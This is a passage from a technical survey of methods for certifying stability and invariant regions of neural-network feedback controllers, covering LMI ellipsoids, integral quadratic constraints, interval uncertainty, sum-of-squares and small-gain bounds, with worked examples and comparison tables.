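The calculation above assumed $|s| \le 1$ to narrow the sector, although its purpose was to bound $s$. The result is valid because the certified interval, with a half-width of at most 0.57, lies inside the assumed one. If we assume $|s| \le 0.1$ instead, the best half-width is 0.126, which exceeds 0.1, so the certificate is invalid. If we assume $|s| \le 5$, the control action at the edge no longer offsets the plant's growth, and no certificate exists. The sector for all real inputs fails for the same reason, since it allows zero control action.

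Once a valid set is known, it can serve as the next assumption. Recomputing the sector from 0.178 gives 0.127, and later rounds approach 0.126, the true smallest invariant interval.

For a network with many neurons, Yin and colleagues put the check into the SDP. They assume that each pre-activation in the first layer stays within $\delta_i$ of its equilibrium value and obtain the bounds for later layers by interval propagation. With an equilibrium at zero, the assumption holds on the whole ellipsoid exactly when

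$$W_i^0 P^{-1} (W_i^0)^\top \le \delta_i^2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} \delta_i^2 & W_i^0 \\ (W_i^0)^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

where $W_i^0$ is row $i$ of the first weight matrix. This is linear in $P$, so the solver can only return ellipsoids on which its assumption is true. If each measurement $j$ can be off by $\bar{e}_j$, the pre-activation changes by up to $\sum_j |W_{ij}^0| \bar{e}_j$, and one has to subtract this sum from $\delta_i$ first. The same LMI with $c^\top$ and $d$ in place of $W_i^0$ and $\delta_i$ keeps the ellipsoid within a safety limit $|c^\top s| \le d$.

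The user still has to choose $\delta_i$. Small values make the sectors narrow but force the ellipsoid to be small, and large values do the opposite. Yin and colleagues suggest setting all the $\delta_i$ to one number and trying a grid of values. A persistent disturbance adds a second scalar to the search.

### Lyapunov functions and constraints that link time steps

Yin and colleagues consider the case without a persistent disturbance, where the plant should return to its equilibrium rather than just stay near it. They require $V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t)$ everywhere in the ellipsoid except at the equilibrium. A function with this property is a Lyapunov function, which acts like an energy that the loop keeps losing. The ellipsoid is then invariant and lies in the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the plant converges to the equilibrium. The condition contains no $\alpha$,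 so it is an LMI for fixed $\delta_i$.

The aim is now to find the largest ellipsoid rather than the smallest. Maximising its volume means minimising $\log\det P$, which is not a convex problem, so Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of $P$ instead.

Their framework also covers plants that are only partly linear. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes a component by an inequality that holds for sums over time:

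$$\sum_{t=0}^{N} r_t^\top M r_t \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } N ,$$

where a linear filter computes $r_t$ from the component's past and present inputs and outputs. A constraint that holds at every step, such as a sector, is a special case. In their first example, an inverted pendulum, the component is $\theta - \sin\theta$, the difference between the pendulum and its linear model. For angles within ±0.73 radians (42 degrees), it lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087. The certified ellipsoid has to stay within those angles, just as it has to respect the pre-activation bounds.

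Sums over time can also describe the neurons more precisely. For a $\tanh$ neuron, let $g_t = z_t - y_t$ be the part of the pre-activation that the neuron removes, with $g_{-1} = 0$. The off-by-one constraint compares neighbouring time steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N} y_t\,(g_t - g_{t-1}) \ge 0 .$$

Both $y$ and $g$ increase with $z$, so $y$ is an increasing function of $g$. Let $H(g)$ be the area under this function from 0 to $g$, which is never negative. Each term of the sum is at least $H(g_t) - H(g_{t-1})$, and these differences add up to $H(g_N)$, so the sum is nonnegative. A single term can be negative, so no constraint on one step expresses the same information.

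Yin and colleagues tested the off-by-one constraints on a car that a network with two layers of 32 $\tanh$ neurons keeps in its lane at 28 metres per second. The steering actuator may deviate from its command by an unknown linear dynamic effect with a gain of at most 0.1. Adding the constraints to the sectors raised $\det(P^{-1})$, restricted to the car's four states, from $3.2 \times 10^5$ to $1.1 \times 10^6$. The certified region is an ellipsoid, whose volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so it grew by a factor of about 1.9. The paper calls the volume proportional to the determinant itself, which would give a factor of 3.4. The largest $\delta$ for which the SDP had a solution rose from 0.67 to 1.4. The drawback is that the filter adds one state per neuron, so $P$ gains 64 rows.

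These certificates do not cover persistent disturbances. The steering error is proportional to the command and vanishes at the equilibrium. A bend in the road is a persistent disturbance. Yin and colleagues trained the network on bends with radii down to 200 metres but set the curvature to zero in the analysis, so the certificate applies only to straight roads. At 28 metres per second, a 200-metre bend requires a sideways acceleration of 3.9 metres per second squared.

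IQCs may need adjusting before they are combined with the disturbance version of the ellipsoid LMI. Applying $V(s_{t+1}) \le \alpha V(s_t) + \dots$ repeatedly gives each step's constraint term a weight, which is multiplied by $\alpha$ for every step back in time. A sum that is nonnegative without these weights may be negative with them. For example, the terms 1 and −1 add up to zero, but with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the weighted sum is $\tfrac12 - 1 = -\tfrac12$. For the off-by-one constraint, replacing $g_{t-1}$ with $\alpha g_{t-1}$ fixes this. Each term is then at least $H(g_t) - \alpha H(g_{t-1})$, and the weighted sum is again nonnegative.

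### Plants with uncertain coefficients

A model's coefficients are rarely known exactly. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) allows every entry of $A$ and $B$ to lie anywhere in a known interval. The Lyapunov condition contains products such as $A^\top P A$, but a Schur complement turns it into an LMI that is linear in $A$ and $B$. This LMI holds for all matrices in the intervals if it holds at the corners, where every entry is at its lowest or highest value. Because the same $P$ works for all of these matrices, the stability result still holds if the coefficients change from step to step.

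With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there can be $2^{n(n+m)}$ corners, which is 64 for a pendulum and $2^{96}$ for eight states and four actions. Zhang and Xu avoid the enumeration by bounding each uncertain entry's effect separately. If an entry deviates from its central value by $f$ with $|f| \le \rho$, it contributes a term of the form $2fab$ to the quadratic form, and

$$2fab \le \gamma \rho^2 a^2 + \frac{b^2}{\gamma} \quad \text{for every } \gamma > 0 .$$

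The right-hand side no longer contains $f$, and the solver chooses $\gamma$. The three LMIs derived from this idea provably have solutions in exactly the same cases, so one can use the smallest.

The tests used chains of carts connected by springs, with spring constants and damping coefficients known to within 5 percent. Each cart adds two states and one action.

| Carts | Corner LMI: time (s) | Smallest relaxed LMI: time (s) | Corner LMI: volume | Relaxed LMI: volume |
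|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 | 0.142 | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 | 0.169 | 2051 | 2036 |
| 4 | not finished in 3 hours | 0.320 | – | 22473 |

For three carts, solving the relaxed LMI is about 4,000 times faster than enumerating corners and certifies a region less than 1 percent smaller, so enumeration has little benefit in these examples.

Independent intervals can still describe the real uncertainty poorly. In Zhang and Xu's pendulum example, only the length is unknown, but it affects several matrix entries at once, so the intervals include combinations of entries that no length produces. Zhang and Xu use the same trained network as Yin and colleagues, but they linearise the pendulum and use a friction coefficient of 0.05 instead of the 0.5 printed in the earlier paper, so the two certified regions are not comparable.

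### Invariant sets that are not ellipsoids

Sum-of-squares methods allow polynomial plants and more flexible shapes. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* uses the exact polynomial description of ReLU neurons and lets the Lyapunov function depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state. Unlike a single quadratic function of the state, this function can change its form wherever a neuron switches.

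The paper includes a warning about proofs restricted to a region. Consider the unstable loop $s_{t+1} = 2s_t$ and the function $V(s) = \tfrac15 (s^2 - 4)^2$. For $s^2 \le \tfrac14$,

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = 4.8\, s_t^2 - 3\, s_t^4 ,$$

which is positive away from zero. $V$ is never negative and decreases at every step inside the region, yet the state runs away. $V$ has a local maximum at the equilibrium, so losing "energy" here means moving outwards. One cure is to allow only functions that are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and then to find a level set that fits inside the region. The other is to prove that the region itself is invariant.

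In the second approach, the region is $q \ge 0$ with an unknown polynomial $q$, and we must prove that $q$ at the next state is nonnegative whenever $q$ at the current state is. The multiplier of $q$ is also unknown, so the condition again contains a product of two unknowns, now polynomials instead of a scalar and a matrix. The algorithm therefore alternates between two SDPs. The first holds the region's shape fixed and enlarges the region, and the second holds the multipliers of $q$ fixed and changes the shape without losing any state already certified. The algorithm starts from a small ellipsoid obtained from the linearised loop. Every intermediate result is a valid certificate, so one can stop at any time.

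The method assumes a known plant without external disturbances. It could include a bounded disturbance $w$, because $1 - w^\top w \ge 0$ is another polynomial inequality, but $w$ would add variables to programs that already contain every neuron at two time steps. The method would also have to drop the requirement to converge to the equilibrium, since a persistent disturbance prevents convergence.

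### Bounding signals instead of states

Wang and colleagues handle persistent disturbances without a Lyapunov function. They start from the small-gain argument of robust control. Suppose the network's output is at most $\gamma$ times its input, and the plant amplifies actions into measurements by a factor of at most $G$. The loop then stays bounded if $\gamma G < 1$.

Their improvement is to replace the gain $\gamma$ by a certified bound on one range. Without model error, it is enough to find numbers $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{u}$, here for one measurement and one action, with

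$$|f(x)| \le \bar{u} \ \text{ for all } |x| \le \bar{x}, \qquad G_w \bar{w} + G_u \bar{u} \le \bar{x} .$$

The factor $G_u$ is the sum of the absolute effects that a unit action at one step has on all later measurements, and $G_w$ is the same sum for a unit disturbance. If the measurements have stayed within $\bar{x}$ so far, then the first condition ensures that the actions have stayed within $\bar{u}$, and the second ensures that the next measurement stays within $\bar{x}$. This argument assumes that the plant starts at rest. Any verifier, including DeepSDP, can be used to prove the first condition, and the network may be discontinuous, for example because of quantisation.

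The small-gain argument fails for the stable plant $s_{t+1} = 0.8 s_t + u_t + w_t$ with $u_t = -\tfrac12\tanh(s_t)$ and $|w_t| \le 0.1$. A unit action or disturbance adds $1, 0.8, 0.64, \dots$ to the following states. These sum to 5, so $G_u = G_w = 5$. The network's gain is 0.5, and $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ exceeds 1. The improved condition holds with $\bar{x} = 3$, because $5 \times 0.1 + 5 \times \tfrac12\tanh(3) \approx 2.99$, which is below 3.

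The true bound is 0.144, about twenty times lower. Both arguments rely only on the size of the action and do not account for the fact that it always pushes the state back towards zero. Moving a linear part of the controller into the plant accounts for this. Writing $u = -\tfrac12 s + d$ with $d = \tfrac12(s - \tanh s)$ gives $s_{t+1} = 0.3 s_t + d_t + w_t$, and both factors fall to $1/0.7$. The remainder $d$ is tiny for small $s$, and the condition now holds with $\bar{x} = 0.144$. The same step extends the method to an unstable plant if the linear part stabilises it. DeepSDP can also bound $d$.

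Wang and colleagues report a result for a trained cart-pole controller that is five times better than that of the traditional method based on the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Imitating a robust controller

The remainder $d$ in the last example acts as a disturbance on the control signal. Engineers who design the controller themselves can build a whole proof on this. Suppose that a controller $\kappa$ keeps a set $\mathcal{E}$ invariant even if something adds an error of up to $\mu$ to its action at every step. Train a network to imitate $\kappa$, and then prove that

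$$|f(s + e) - \kappa(s)| \le \mu \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{E} \text{ and every permitted } e .$$

The network's action is then $\kappa(s)$ plus an error that $\kappa$ was designed to tolerate, so $\mathcal{E}$ is invariant under the network too. The original controller's guarantee, including its protection against disturbances on the plant, therefore also holds for the network. Verifying the network requires no plant model, which makes the approach attractive for nonlinear predictive control, where the plant would be hard to express in an LMI.

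The difficulty of proving the error bound depends on $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is linear, each side of the bound is one claim to prove with DeepSDP. A predictive controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost is piecewise affine, so mixed-integer programming can compare it with a ReLU network. For a nonlinear predictive controller, there is generally no formula for $\kappa$. If there are only a few state variables, one option is to check the error on a grid and bound it between the grid points. A low training error doesn't prove the bound, because the mean-squared loss that Fazlyab and colleagues used measures the average error and the proof needs the maximum.

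Tolerating the network's error also uses up part of the actuator's range. On the box $|s_i| \le 0.65$ for the plant of Fazlyab and colleagues, full braking at the corner left a margin of 0.09. The action enters the first state with a factor of 1, so no robust controller for that box can tolerate an error above 0.09, or 4.5 percent of the actuator's range. A less accurate network would need a smaller box. The approach can reject a safe network, because a large deviation from $\kappa$ may well push the plant in a harmless direction.

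### What each approach assumes about the plant

| Approach | Plant model | Uncertainty covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box test | known, linear | none in the published example | state never leaves the box |
| Ellipsoid LMI with disturbance | known, linear | every bounded sequence of errors and pushes | state never leaves the ellipsoid |
| Yin and colleagues | linear, plus components with known IQCs | model errors that vanish at equilibrium | state returns to equilibrium |
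| Zhang and Xu | linear, entries in known intervals | wrong or changing coefficients | state returns to equilibrium |
| Sum of squares | known, polynomial | none | state returns to equilibrium |
| Wang and colleagues | linear, plus a bounded model error | every bounded sequence of errors and pushes | signals stay within limits |
| Imitation of a robust controller | any that the controller's own proof allows | same as for the original controller | same as for the original controller |

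A proof of convergence to the equilibrium is the wrong certificate for sensor noise that never stops, however large its region of attraction. The strict decrease of $V$ tolerates small disturbances, but the LMI does not show how large they may be. Their maximum size can be found by fixing $P$ from such a certificate and solving the disturbance version of the LMI for the largest tolerable $w$. With $P$ and $\alpha$ fixed, scaling the disturbance limit to $w^\top w \le \omega$ changes only the constant terms, and a bisection over $\omega$ finds the largest tolerable value.
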